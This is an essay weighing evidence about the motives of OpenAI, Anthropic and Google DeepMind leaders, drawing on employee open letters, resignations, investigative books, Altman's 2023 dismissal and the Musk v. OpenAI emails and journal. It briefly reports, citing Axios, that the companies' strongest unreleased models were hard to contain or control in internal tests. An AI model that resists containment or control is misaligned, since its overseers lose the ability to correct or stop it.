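In April 2025, 12 former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. They opposed a planned restructuring that they believed would take control away from OpenAI's nonprofit. Most of their evidence concerned what leaders had told staff. They recalled that OpenAI had cited nonprofit control to recruit people, and that Altman had told a company meeting in late 2020 that the nonprofit's oversight was paramount. OpenAI replied that the nonprofit would remain and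 its mission would not change.

A profit-driven company would also have found the mission useful for recruiting. One of the 12, Todor Markov, went further and described the company's charter as a smoke screen for attracting and keeping idealistic staff. Markov could report what Altman had told employees but had to infer that Altman hadn't meant it.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026 a far larger group published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The group worried that AI systems would soon do most AI research themselves, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It did not yet ask any company to slow down.

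The GitHub user akrolsmir copied the list on release day, when it had 1,134 signatories, 867 of them named. Of the 1,134, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The total had reached 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison (2026) published *Open letters about AI development*. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the statement, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), quotes estimates based on LinkedIn headcounts that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed by the first evening.

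The statement contains no new evidence, but some signatories added comments about their own work. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote that Claude models were taking over more of the work every month and had significantly sped up the team's progress. Swante Scholz of Google worried that the company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe more likely. Others were more doubtful. Danny Sawyer, also of Google, thought pacing could do more harm than good if governments rushed it, but signed because planning ahead seemed better than improvising.

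Mild wording made this breadth possible. Mowshowitz admires the drafting because people could sign without agreeing on how large the danger was or whether anyone should act now. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about extinction from AI, complained that the wording was still "softpedaling" and that "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's security failures to the end of humanity. Both are right, since the drafters gained signatures by asking people to agree to less, so an observer can infer less about each signer from the signature.

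Many of them also risked little by signing. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement within about a day, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it himself. An Anthropic engineer who signed therefore took much less risk than the 13 people who signed "A Right to Warn". Even so, nearly a quarter of the release-day signatories withheld their names, so some of them presumably still expected that signing publicly would harm them.

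### The resignations

Jan Leike resigned in May 2024 as joint head of the OpenAI team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. He wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products and that his team had struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had publicly pledged a share of its supply to the team's work. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Leike joined Anthropic later that month.

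Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left in February 2026. In his farewell letter he wrote that he had repeatedly seen, both in himself and in the organisation, how hard it was to let values govern actions, but described no particular decision. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that he was leaving partly to write poetry. It also reported that an OpenAI researcher had left over ethical concerns the same week, and that most people at these companies still expected to steer the technology without great harm.

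Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 attracted more attention. Coxon had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and had signed "Pacing the Frontier" six weeks earlier. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff understood them well but were racing because they believed no rival would be as careful.

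Coxon judges Anthropic's motives more favourably than its conduct. He described people who sincerely accept the argument for staying at the frontier but are, in his opinion, wrong to act on it. A departing critic who wanted to hurt the company could instead have called its safety talk marketing.

Two colleagues who stayed supported parts of what he wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that the most senior employees were the most concerned. He said companies keep building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He did not single out either as the real motive, and both may well operate at once.

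David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Those models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could delay releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model inside the company did not make it safe. Both replies are weak evidence of motive, because a company with any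 motive could say the same without committing itself to anything.

### What insiders saw and what they inferred

Insiders often combine an observation with an explanation of it, and the two deserve different amounts of trust.

| Insider | What the insider observed or reported | What the insider inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo (2024) | Microsoft tested a model without the safety board's approval | OpenAI's leaders could not be trusted with AGI |
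| Leike (2024) | A safety team was short of computing power | OpenAI put products ahead of safety |
| Markov (2025) | Altman told staff that nonprofit oversight was paramount | The charter was a smoke screen |
| Coxon (2026) | Colleagues at two companies talked about the danger in different ways | Neither company was acting responsibly |
| Marks (2026) | Senior staff were more worried than junior staff | Companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of rivals |

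Company records could confirm or refute most of the claims in the middle column. Those in the last column are harder to test. An employee knows far more than an outsider, but still faces the problem of observational equivalence. OpenAI's leaders might have denied Leike's team computing power because they cared more about revenue, or because they believed that the mission depended on staying ahead and that new models needed the chips more. Leike could see the shortage, but he would have needed to know the leaders' reasoning to tell these explanations apart.

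Personal interests can distort both columns, though usually the second one more. Someone who has lost an argument with a manager may start to mistake disagreement for bad faith. Leike and Markov both went to work for Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI for staff and customers, so they had some reason to think badly of their old employer. That does not make a shortage of computing power any less real. Coxon is harder to dismiss on these grounds because he criticised both companies.

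Equity, by contrast, usually discourages criticism. Former employees who keep their shares lose money if their criticism lowers the company's value, and those who leave early give up shares they have not yet earned. When Coxon left, Anthropic was reportedly preparing to go public within weeks at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Staff who stayed had an unusually strong financial reason to think well of the company, which makes Hubinger's and Marks's statements more credible.

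Public testimony over-represents unhappy employees, because people who are content with their employer rarely publish an essay when they leave, and reporters have little reason to cover it if they do. LinkedIn lists about 10,000 OpenAI employees. In a workforce of that size, a few angry departures a year would be unsurprising even if the company were well run, so the number of public resignations is poor evidence. Testimony is stronger evidence when people in different jobs report the same specific fact, or when employees who stayed confirm what a former colleague has said.

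### Why executives would ask for a brake

The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. These executives are asking for tools that could slow their own industry, and the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) suggests a possible reason. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if they cooperated.

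Suppose two companies each score 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and its rival scores 0. Each company does better by racing whatever its rival does, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0, so both race and score 1. Each would gladly accept a rule that forced both to slow down, because it would then score 3. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) describes the same logic, citing experts who said the companies want neutral, government-backed checks that would hold everyone to the same rules at the same time.

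The scores could equally stand for humanity's chances, as the executives see them, or for profit. A joint slowdown would save billions of dollars in training costs and might protect the leading companies from newcomers. One signatory from OpenAI, Joseph Krisciunas, called his own endorsement conflicted because he opposed regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. An executive who cares only about money also doesn't want to die in a catastrophe. Mission-driven and profit-driven executives therefore both have good reasons to sign, so their signatures barely help an observer tell them apart.

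The signatures are better evidence of belief. Executives preparing to sell shares to the public have some reason to play down the chance of losing control of their product, and these executives did the opposite. So it is hard to argue that they keep building because they have not noticed the danger. Their signatures also create a small tying-hands cost, in Quek's terms. If a government proposes a specific rule for pacing AI development and the executives' companies lobby against it, critics can quote the executives' request back to them.

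## Books and investigative reporting on how the companies are run

Journalists can interview dozens of people about the same meeting and compare their answers with documents from the time, which no single former employee can do. Four books and one long magazine article apply this method to OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* and Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* both came out in May 2025. Hao drew on more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees, according to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, which summarises an adaptation of her book in the Atlantic. Hagey conducted more than 250 interviews, including with Sam Altman, according to PrometheusRoot's catalogue entry for *The Optimist*. Parmy Olson's *Supremacy* (2024) follows Altman and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, as rivals. Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026) is about Hassabis,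 who spoke with Mallaby for more than 30 hours, according to CFR, the think tank where Mallaby works.

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Sam Altman in the New Yorker in April 2026 and discuss it in a WNYC Studios radio interview, *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*. They obtained internal papers, which Tech Brew describes as secret memos by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and notes that Dario Amodei took before leaving to found Anthropic.

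| Work | Access and evidence | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
| Hao, *Empire of AI* | More than 90 OpenAI insiders | AI companies resemble colonial empires |
| Hagey, *The Optimist* | More than 250 interviews, including Altman | Altman's character has changed little since his youth |
| Olson, *Supremacy* | Reporting on both companies, including DeepMind's dispute with Google | Microsoft and Google bent two idealistic projects to commercial ends |
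| Mallaby, *The Infinity Machine* | More than 30 hours with Hassabis, plus colleagues | Hassabis wanted both knowledge and safety, and attempts to govern AI kept failing |
| Farrow and Marantz, New Yorker | More than 100 people; over a dozen talks with Altman; about 70 pages of Sutskever's memos; more than 200 pages related to Amodei's notes | OpenAI abandoned its safety-first mission as it grew, under a leader whom colleagues could not trust |

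Transformer's *Book Review* calls Hao's reporting exemplary but her economic argument one-sided, and says Hagey is sometimes too quick to give Altman the last word. Transformer takes the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously and Hao largely dismisses it, which may partly explain its verdict on Hao. Hao's and Hagey's books agree far more on what happened inside OpenAI than on how to interpret it.

### Why OpenAI's board dismissed Altman

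On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman for being "not consistently candid in his communications", and gave no details. Fortune (2023) noted that the exact reasons were still unknown the next day. Altman was back in charge within days.

The board's reason for firing Altman matters because the board existed to put the mission ahead of investors' profits. If the directors fired him because he was choosing profit over safety, his reinstatement shows that profit prevailed. It shows much less about the company's aims if they fired him because they had caught him lying.

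Early reports favoured the first explanation. The Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence* described years of tension between people who feared AI's power and others who saw a chance of profit and prestige. According to Big Think's summary, Hao's opening chapter also describes an ideological split. Altman's side thought only a for-profit company could raise enough money to build AGI, while the other side feared private capital would stop AGI from serving its purpose.

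Hagey puts more weight on personal conflict. In TWiT's *The Optimist's Gambit*, a write-up of a podcast interview, she describes a year-long struggle over who should sit on the board and specific occasions when directors felt misled. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #12*, a commentary on an extract from her book, goes further and argues that Altman's dismissal had nothing to do with AI safety and that his allies spread the story that it did. Farrow and Marantz describe many small deceptions that together convinced Sutskever that Altman should not control such a powerful technology. They found no single decisive offence.

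Still, the accounts share most of their facts. Transformer notes that Hao corroborates nearly everything in Hagey's book, including the finding that Sutskever and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, initiated the dismissal. Most people had assumed that the independent directors did. Mowshowitz lists the main allegations in Hagey's extract, some of which an outsider could check more easily than others.

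| Allegation | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Altman told the board that a joint safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4, when it had approved one | Helen Toner, a director, looked into it and found one approval |
| He told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from safety review | Sutskever's file, which rested largely on screenshots from Murati's Slack messages; the head lawyer denied saying it |
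| He told Sutskever that another director, Tasha McCauley, wanted Toner off the board | The recollections of the people involved |
| He did not tell the board about ChatGPT before its release | Directors' recollections |
| He did not tell the board that he owned OpenAI's investment fund | Directors' recollections; Altman said the ownership was temporary and for tax reasons |

The agreement between the accounts is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of their material has one origin. Murati's screenshots went into Sutskever's memos, the memos went to the board, and reporters later drew on the same people and documents. Suppose one credible report raises the probability of an allegation from 50% to 75%. Three such reports would raise it to 96% if they were independent, but it would stay at 75% if all three relied on the same memo.

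The memos also don't show what share of Altman's statements were false. A chief executive has thousands of conversations a year, and a colleague who looks for false statements will probably find some, even if the executive is honest but careless. The GPT-4 Turbo case is harder to excuse as carelessness because Altman made a specific claim about a safety check, and the lawyer he cited contradicted it.

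On balance the evidence favours dishonesty over ideology as the immediate cause of Altman's dismissal. Toner said, in remarks reported by Fortune (2024), that all four directors who voted to dismiss him had concluded that they could not believe what he told them. But the two explanations overlap more than Mowshowitz allows, because directors can hardly oversee safety if they cannot trust what they hear about it. Several of the alleged deceptions were about safety reviews, and Toner said that Altman began trying to remove her after she co-wrote a paper that praised Anthropic's approach to safety above OpenAI's.

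Dishonesty makes Altman's own account of his motives less informative, but it doesn't reveal what those motives are, since people can lie for money, for power or for a cause they believe in. One person familiar with the board told Bajekal and Perrigo, for their TIME profile of Altman, that he cared about the mission and about humanity but also showed a clear pattern of "really seeking power in an extreme way". After 18 months of work, Farrow could say only that Altman "very often wants what you want in this moment".

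### How Altman came back

The directors had a case against Altman but barely explained it. Mowshowitz, following Hagey, says they stayed quiet largely to protect Murati as their source, and didn't tell Murati herself why they had acted when they asked her to take over. She then turned against them, and the staff backed Altman.

In The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow recalls that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, could not get an explanation either. Some investors who fought for Altman's return later told Farrow they would have worried more had they known the full allegations. Their support is therefore weak evidence that they knowingly chose profit over safety. It is better evidence that the board's legal power to dismiss a chief executive had little force without the backing of investors and employees.

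The departing directors insisted on an outside investigation. The law firm WilmerHale carried it out but, according to Farrow, did not put its findings in writing. OpenAI published only an 800-word press release that blamed a breakdown in trust, whereas WilmerHale's investigations of Enron and WorldCom had produced hundreds of published pages. Lawyers often avoid written findings when they expect lawsuits, so the missing report does not prove that OpenAI had something to hide. But a company that wanted to restore confidence in its chief executive had an obvious reason to publish one. Altman told Farrow he believed everyone who joined the board later had heard the oral briefing. A person with direct knowledge called this a lie, though Farrow allows that Altman may have been misinformed.

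### The plan to play governments off against each other

Farrow and Marantz also describe a 2017 episode that bears more directly on motive. Page Hedley, OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, had presented ideas for avoiding an arms race, including a coalition of AI developers. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, a co-founder, kept asking how OpenAI would raise more money and win. According to interviews and records from the time, Brockman proposed playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps through a bidding war. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the aim as a prisoner's dilemma in which every country would feel it had to fund the company.

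OpenAI told the reporters that this was one of many ideas it had considered, and a company that drops an idea has not revealed a preference for it. But executives discussed the approach with at least one potential donor, and abandoned it only after several employees talked about quitting. Hedley inferred that the prospect of losing staff influenced Altman more than the risk of a war, and the sequence of events fits that inference. The episode shows idealistic employees restraining their managers while OpenAI was still entirely a nonprofit.

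### DeepMind's bid for independence from Google

DeepMind's founders tried to protect their mission from inside a much larger company. They started DeepMind in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. The conditions of the sale included a degree of independence and a headquarters in London, according to *Book Review: The Infinity Machine*, published in a Substack newsletter about AI books. Google then covered DeepMind's large losses.

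DeepMind's leaders spent years asking for more formal autonomy. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, reported that their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use. Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. techyes' *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* credits the news to Olson, then at the Wall Street Journal.

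In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) presented the merger as an attempt to speed up work and avoid falling behind.

The founders' wish for independence is weak evidence of their motives, because people would ask for it whether they wanted to protect the public or to run their own company. *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, posted on the forum LessWrong, identifies two ambitions in Mallaby's portrait of Hassabis: to understand reality better than Newton or Einstein did, and to play a pivotal part in humanity's encounter with another kind of intelligence. Both would be easier to pursue without Google's interference. The proposed legal structure is stronger evidence, because a nonprofit-style company would have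 limited what the founders themselves could earn. Proposing one counts against money as their main motive, though not against prestige or power.

Google's refusal shows that it had the final say, but it is weak evidence about Google's motives, since almost any owner that had bought a company and funded its losses would want to keep control of it. A subsidiary's mission binds the parent only if the parent has signed a contract that others can enforce, and DeepMind's founders had the most leverage to demand one before they sold. After the sale, Google controlled the budget and could merge DeepMind with another division, as it eventually did. The founders could threaten to leave, but they would have needed another source of money and computing power.

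The Wire's review of *The Infinity Machine* describes a long series of failed governance experiments, including an independent panel that reviewed DeepMind's health care work and OpenAI's nonprofit board. OpenAI's board had the kind of formal control that DeepMind's leaders sought, but it could not make its dismissal of the chief executive last.

### Rivals, anonymous sources and corrections

Several important witnesses against Altman now compete with him, so they have commercial reasons to want him distrusted. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) points out that Sutskever and Amodei left to found their own AI companies, and Murati did the same. Amodei's notes and Sutskever's memos are more credible than new interviews would be, because both date from their time at OpenAI. But someone still chose which pages the reporters would see.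 Papers that both sides must hand over in a lawsuit, such as Brockman's journal, leave less room for such selection.

Readers also can't tell whether anonymous sources are independent. NonZero Newsletter notes that many of the statements about Altman's duplicity in the New Yorker are anonymous, and ten such sources could have seen ten incidents or heard about the same one. Stories can also spread widely without evidence. Farrow spent months investigating lurid claims about Altman's private life that people across the industry repeated as common knowledge, and he found nothing to support them. He reported that intermediaries of Elon Musk, some of them paid, were circulating dossiers.

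Even a named witness may not settle a dispute. Altman ran Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, until 2019. Farrow and Marantz report at second hand that Paul Graham, a co-founder, told colleagues that Altman "had been lying to us all the time". Graham disputed their account of Altman's exit in a post on X. He had said in 2024 that Y Combinator did not fire Altman and had only told him that it would need someone else to run it if he meant to work full-time on OpenAI. Hagey reports that Jessica Livingston, another co-founder, was surprised and hurt to learn how much time Altman was spending there, which fits Graham's version. The partners could also have distrusted Altman and still parted with him by asking him to choose between the two jobs. Graham's denial deserves more weight than a second-hand quotation because he was there, but he too has an interest in how the decision looks.

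Altman replied to the New Yorker in a blog post after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quotes him as saying that he was not proud of being conflict-averse or of "handling myself badly" in the conflict with the board, but had been "always working for the mission". The admission is credible because it was embarrassing to make, but the claim about the mission is weak evidence of his motives because he could make it whether or not it was true. OpenAI also disputes some details, including a report that it recorded one director's vote against the for-profit conversion as an abstention.

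Documents can mislead too. Hao wrote that a proposed Google data centre in Chile could use more than 1,000 times as much water as the whole population of Cerrillos, a district of about 88,000 people. WIRED (2025) reported that Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington, had alerted her to the mistake. A government document had given residents' water use in litres when the figures were in cubic metres, which are 1,000 times larger. As written, it implied that each resident used about 58 litres a year, or less than a glass a day. Hao (2025) published a correction in December that lowered the ratio to about 1.05. She accepted full responsibility and also corrected a passage that had confused water use with water consumption. The error doesn't affect her reporting on OpenAI, but she had relied on a document without checking whether its figures were plausible.

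Narrative accounts tend to overemphasize a founder's character, because deceit makes a better story than operating costs. Hagey traces Altman's habits to Loopt, his first start-up, where senior staff asked the board to replace him and where he played up fears about privacy to present the company as unusually safe. This pattern is persuasive as an account of Altman, but it explains less about why OpenAI became more commercial, since DeepMind also increasingly yielded to commercial pressure under a very different leader. Mowshowitz thinks that OpenAI could easily have carried on under another chief executive in 2023. That person might have been more honest with the board, but would have faced the same competitors and computing costs.

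## The OpenAI founders' emails and journal in Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public the founders' emails to one another and one founder's private journal, written while they were deciding what kind of organisation to build. Reporters can rarely obtain such documents. Musk founded OpenAI in December 2015 with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. He left the board in February 2018 and sued in federal court in August 2024. By then he had given the nonprofit about $38 million. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 ruling by Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, lists quarterly payments of $5 million and $12.7 million for office rent, which Musk kept paying until September 2020.

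Musk's central claim was breach of charitable trust. A donor who gives money for a specific charitable purpose can create such a trust, and whoever accepts the money must then use it for that purpose. Musk said he had donated on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source. OpenAI denied that his gifts had any conditions.

In discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents, Musk's lawyers obtained a journal that Brockman kept on his computer. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud*, nobody knew about it until January 2026. Unlike a mission statement, a journal isn't written to win over an audience. The founders' emails fall between the two. They weren't meant for the public, but Altman wanted Musk's money in 2015, so he had reason to write what Musk would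 like to read.

### Purpose, openness and pledges

Altman proposed the project to Musk in May 2015. He thought that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, so "someone other than Google" should do it first. Altman made this early form of the stay-at-the-frontier argument privately, before he had an AI company to defend. That counts against the suspicion that OpenAI invented the argument later to excuse its commercial growth.

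In the same email, Altman suggested that a nonprofit could hold the technology for the world while its staff earned "startup-like compensation if it works". In June he added that safety should be a first-class requirement. He wanted researchers to get shares in start-ups backed by Y Combinator, which he then ran, so that their reward wouldn't depend on what they built. He was thinking about private gain from the first message, and also about how to stop it from distorting the work.

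The founders were frank that the mission would help them recruit. Three days before the launch, Musk wrote that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. Some recruits gave up a lot of money. Brockman noted in February 2016 that one had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook, while OpenAI's founding team received $275,000 and some start-up shares. Joining was a costly signal for researchers like that, although the chance to work with Sutskever may have mattered to them as much as the mission.

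In private, OpenAI's founders treated openness as more conditional than the company's name implied. In January 2016, Musk forwarded a warning that publishing everything could help someone unscrupulous to build dangerous AI. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal. He wrote that everyone should share the benefits, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". In the meantime, he thought, sharing everything was useful for recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". That reply weakens his later claim that open source was a condition of his gifts, because it shows him accepting an exception within a month of the launch. Sutskever's email is awkward for OpenAI too, because he gave recruitment as a reason for a policy that the public took to be a matter of principle.

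The founders' financial pledges are easier to check. Musk wanted to announce a $1 billion commitment so that OpenAI would not sound hopeless beside Google and Facebook. In an email that OpenAI published in March 2024, he promised to cover whatever other donors didn't provide. The totals below come from the judge's order and a court motion by OpenAI (2025). Brockman's answers come from his deposition (sworn testimony before the trial), as summarised in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman’s deposition* (2026).

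| Pledge | What followed |
|---|---|
| All donors together: $1 billion | About $133.2 million in donations from 2016 to 2020 |
| Musk: whatever the others did not provide | About $38 million |
| Altman: $10 million | Brockman did not believe that Altman had paid it |
| Brockman: $100,000 | Nothing, by his own admission |

Musk can say that he cut back because he had begun to suspect his co-founders of tricking him. Even so, people with almost any motive could have made these promises, and the $38 million he gave is much better evidence of commitment than anything he or the others pledged.

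### The 2017 talks over control

By the summer of 2017 the founders had concluded that donations could not pay for the computing power they needed. Sutskever guessed that AGI would take up to $10 billion of hardware. After a meeting on 13 July, Brockman reported that he and Sutskever agreed with Musk that a nonprofit had been right early on but might no longer be. The message appears in a timeline that OpenAI (2024) published during the lawsuit.

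They fell out over who would control the new company. In messages with Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and acted as go-between, Brockman described Musk as nearly immovable on owning 50% to 60% of the shares. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly, and he described a larger board on which he would have about a quarter of the influence. On 15 September Musk's wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit. The founders called this a "b-corp".

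Five days later Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They feared that Musk would keep absolute control once the company came close to AGI, and reminded him that OpenAI existed to prevent an AGI dictatorship. Although they worked with Altman and were about to stake their careers on him, they couldn't work out his motives. They told him that they didn't understand why he wanted to be chief executive so much, since his stated reasons kept changing, and asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation.

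Their most useful admission was that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and so had not resisted Musk on control. People rarely invent something so embarrassing in the middle of a negotiation. The admission is also direct evidence that money influenced a decision about governance. The hope of wealth had made them more willing to give Musk power, which fits neither side's story.

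Musk replied nine minutes later that he was ending the discussions and would give no more money without a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise, he wrote, he was a fool providing "free funding for you to create a startup". Altman answered the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. Zilis then told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever also wanted to continue with it. One of Musk's lawyers, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, later described such messages as "knowingly false assurances" that served to enrich OpenAI's leaders.

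### Brockman's journal

In September 2017 Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The Information reported that Musk's lawyer Steven Molo used this line at the trial to argue that Brockman was motivated by greed, and contrasted it with a founding document stating that OpenAI was not organised for anyone's private gain. Brockman said in his deposition that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motivation but "definitely mattered". AIChief's *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports Brockman's explanation that he had been trying to work out whether he would be satisfied with his working life.

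In the lines around it, Brockman weighed Musk's terms. He asked himself whether Musk was the leader he would pick, and noted that accepting would "nuke" both the founders' ability to choose and "the economics". So money was one of his reasons for resisting Musk, alongside independence. The entry makes it very unlikely that Brockman cared only about the mission. It is much weaker evidence of whether he cared more about the mission or the money, because almost anyone negotiating for shares in a company that might become enormous would wonder what they could be worth.

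In the "Honest Thoughts" email, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk they were "happy to give up on the equity" if that was what it took to work with him. But the journal also shows that Brockman was privately worried about losing it that same month.

The entry looks worse if Brockman wrote it after assuring Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. Atkins (2026) reported in *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* that Brockman wrote it days after giving that assurance, but the judge's order dates it only to September. In the entry, Brockman considers whether to accept Musk's terms and what they would do to the economics. That fits better with the negotiation that Musk broke off on 20 September, two days before Zilis passed on Brockman's assurance.

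According to OpenAI, by 6 November 2017 Musk wanted Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats and promising not to leave for some time. Over breakfast, the pair concluded that they really wanted the b-corp. Brockman wrote in his notes that day that they couldn't say they were committed to the nonprofit, since "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". Musk's lawyers presented this as proof of a concealed plan, and The Next Web reported that Brockman had described his commitment as a lie.

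The sentence is conditional, however, and OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints the lines that follow, in which Brockman drafted an alternative message telling Musk that they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went. He was working out how to avoid lying, so OpenAI has the better reading of this passage. Its answer to a later line is weaker. There, Brockman predicted that Musk could rightly accuse them of dishonesty, because they still hoped for a for-profit company without him. OpenAI replies that nobody ever told Musk they had accepted his terms, and that Musk and his staff knew what they preferred. That may clear them of a literal lie, but Brockman seems to have worried about leaving Musk with a false impression, and his own words support Musk on that point.

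Later in the same notes, after a meeting with Musk, Brockman wrote that it would "be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without him, and that this would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Brockman was objecting to something the founders might do, though Musk treats the passage as a confession. Brockman testified that the question at the time was whether to remove Musk from the board, which the founders decided not to do. The notes partly support this account, since they record that Sutskever felt it would be immoral to push Musk out.

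Whether they did it later is a matter of interpretation. OpenAI announced its for-profit subsidiary in March 2019, 13 months after Musk resigned. Altman had sent him a draft term sheet in August 2018 and also a draft of the announcement, and Musk asked only that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest. But the judge found no evidence that Altman told him how high the cap on investors' profits was, or told him that substantially all the nonprofit's assets had moved to the new company.

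The entry that helps Musk most dates from a few days after the November meeting. Under the heading "our plan", Brockman wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions" and that perhaps they should switch to a for-profit. The wish for money appears right beside the change of structure, and he had just written down the moral objection to that change. But the entry only considers the switch, and OpenAI spent the following months raising donations. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that they would try their best to remain a nonprofit because "our biggest tool is the moral high ground". Calling it a tool suggests he valued the reputation at least partly for its usefulness. Musk had used the same phrase in September, when he said any new structure must not lose the moral high ground.

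In March 2018, weeks after Musk left the board, Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back". Microsoft still invested $1 billion the following year. Scott had no stake in Musk's grievance, so his surprise is good evidence that the plan looked like a departure from what donors had meant to fund.

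### The trial and the verdict

Judge Gonzalez Rogers had seen many of the emails by March 2025, when she refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that she found them "highly suggestive" but considered it a toss-up whether a charitable trust existed. In January 2026 she sent the case to a jury and quoted the journal at length. At that stage a judge must read the evidence in the way most favourable to the side resisting the motion, here Musk, so her order shows that a reasonable jury could have believed him but doesn't show whether she did.

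The three-week trial took place in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Musk testified for three days and told jurors that the case was simple because "it's not OK to steal a charity", OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. On 4 May Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion. Molo asked him why he had not donated most of it to the nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

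The size of Brockman's stake is poor evidence of what he wanted in 2017, when nobody could have known how much OpenAI would be worth. Molo's question is a better use of it, because Brockman is choosing to keep the shares now and could do otherwise. They are worth about 30 times the sum he once wondered how to reach. askhoma's *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake* reports his testimony that his financial interests still come second to the mission. That could be true, for instance if he plans to give the money away later, but so far he has not visibly had to sacrifice one for the other.

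Altman also testified. The defence argued that Musk's donations had no conditions attached and that OpenAI had to restructure to keep up with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). If the first argument is right, the founders broke no promise to Musk, but that doesn't show why they wanted to restructure. The second is again the argument that OpenAI had to stay at the frontier, and it is consistent with either motive.

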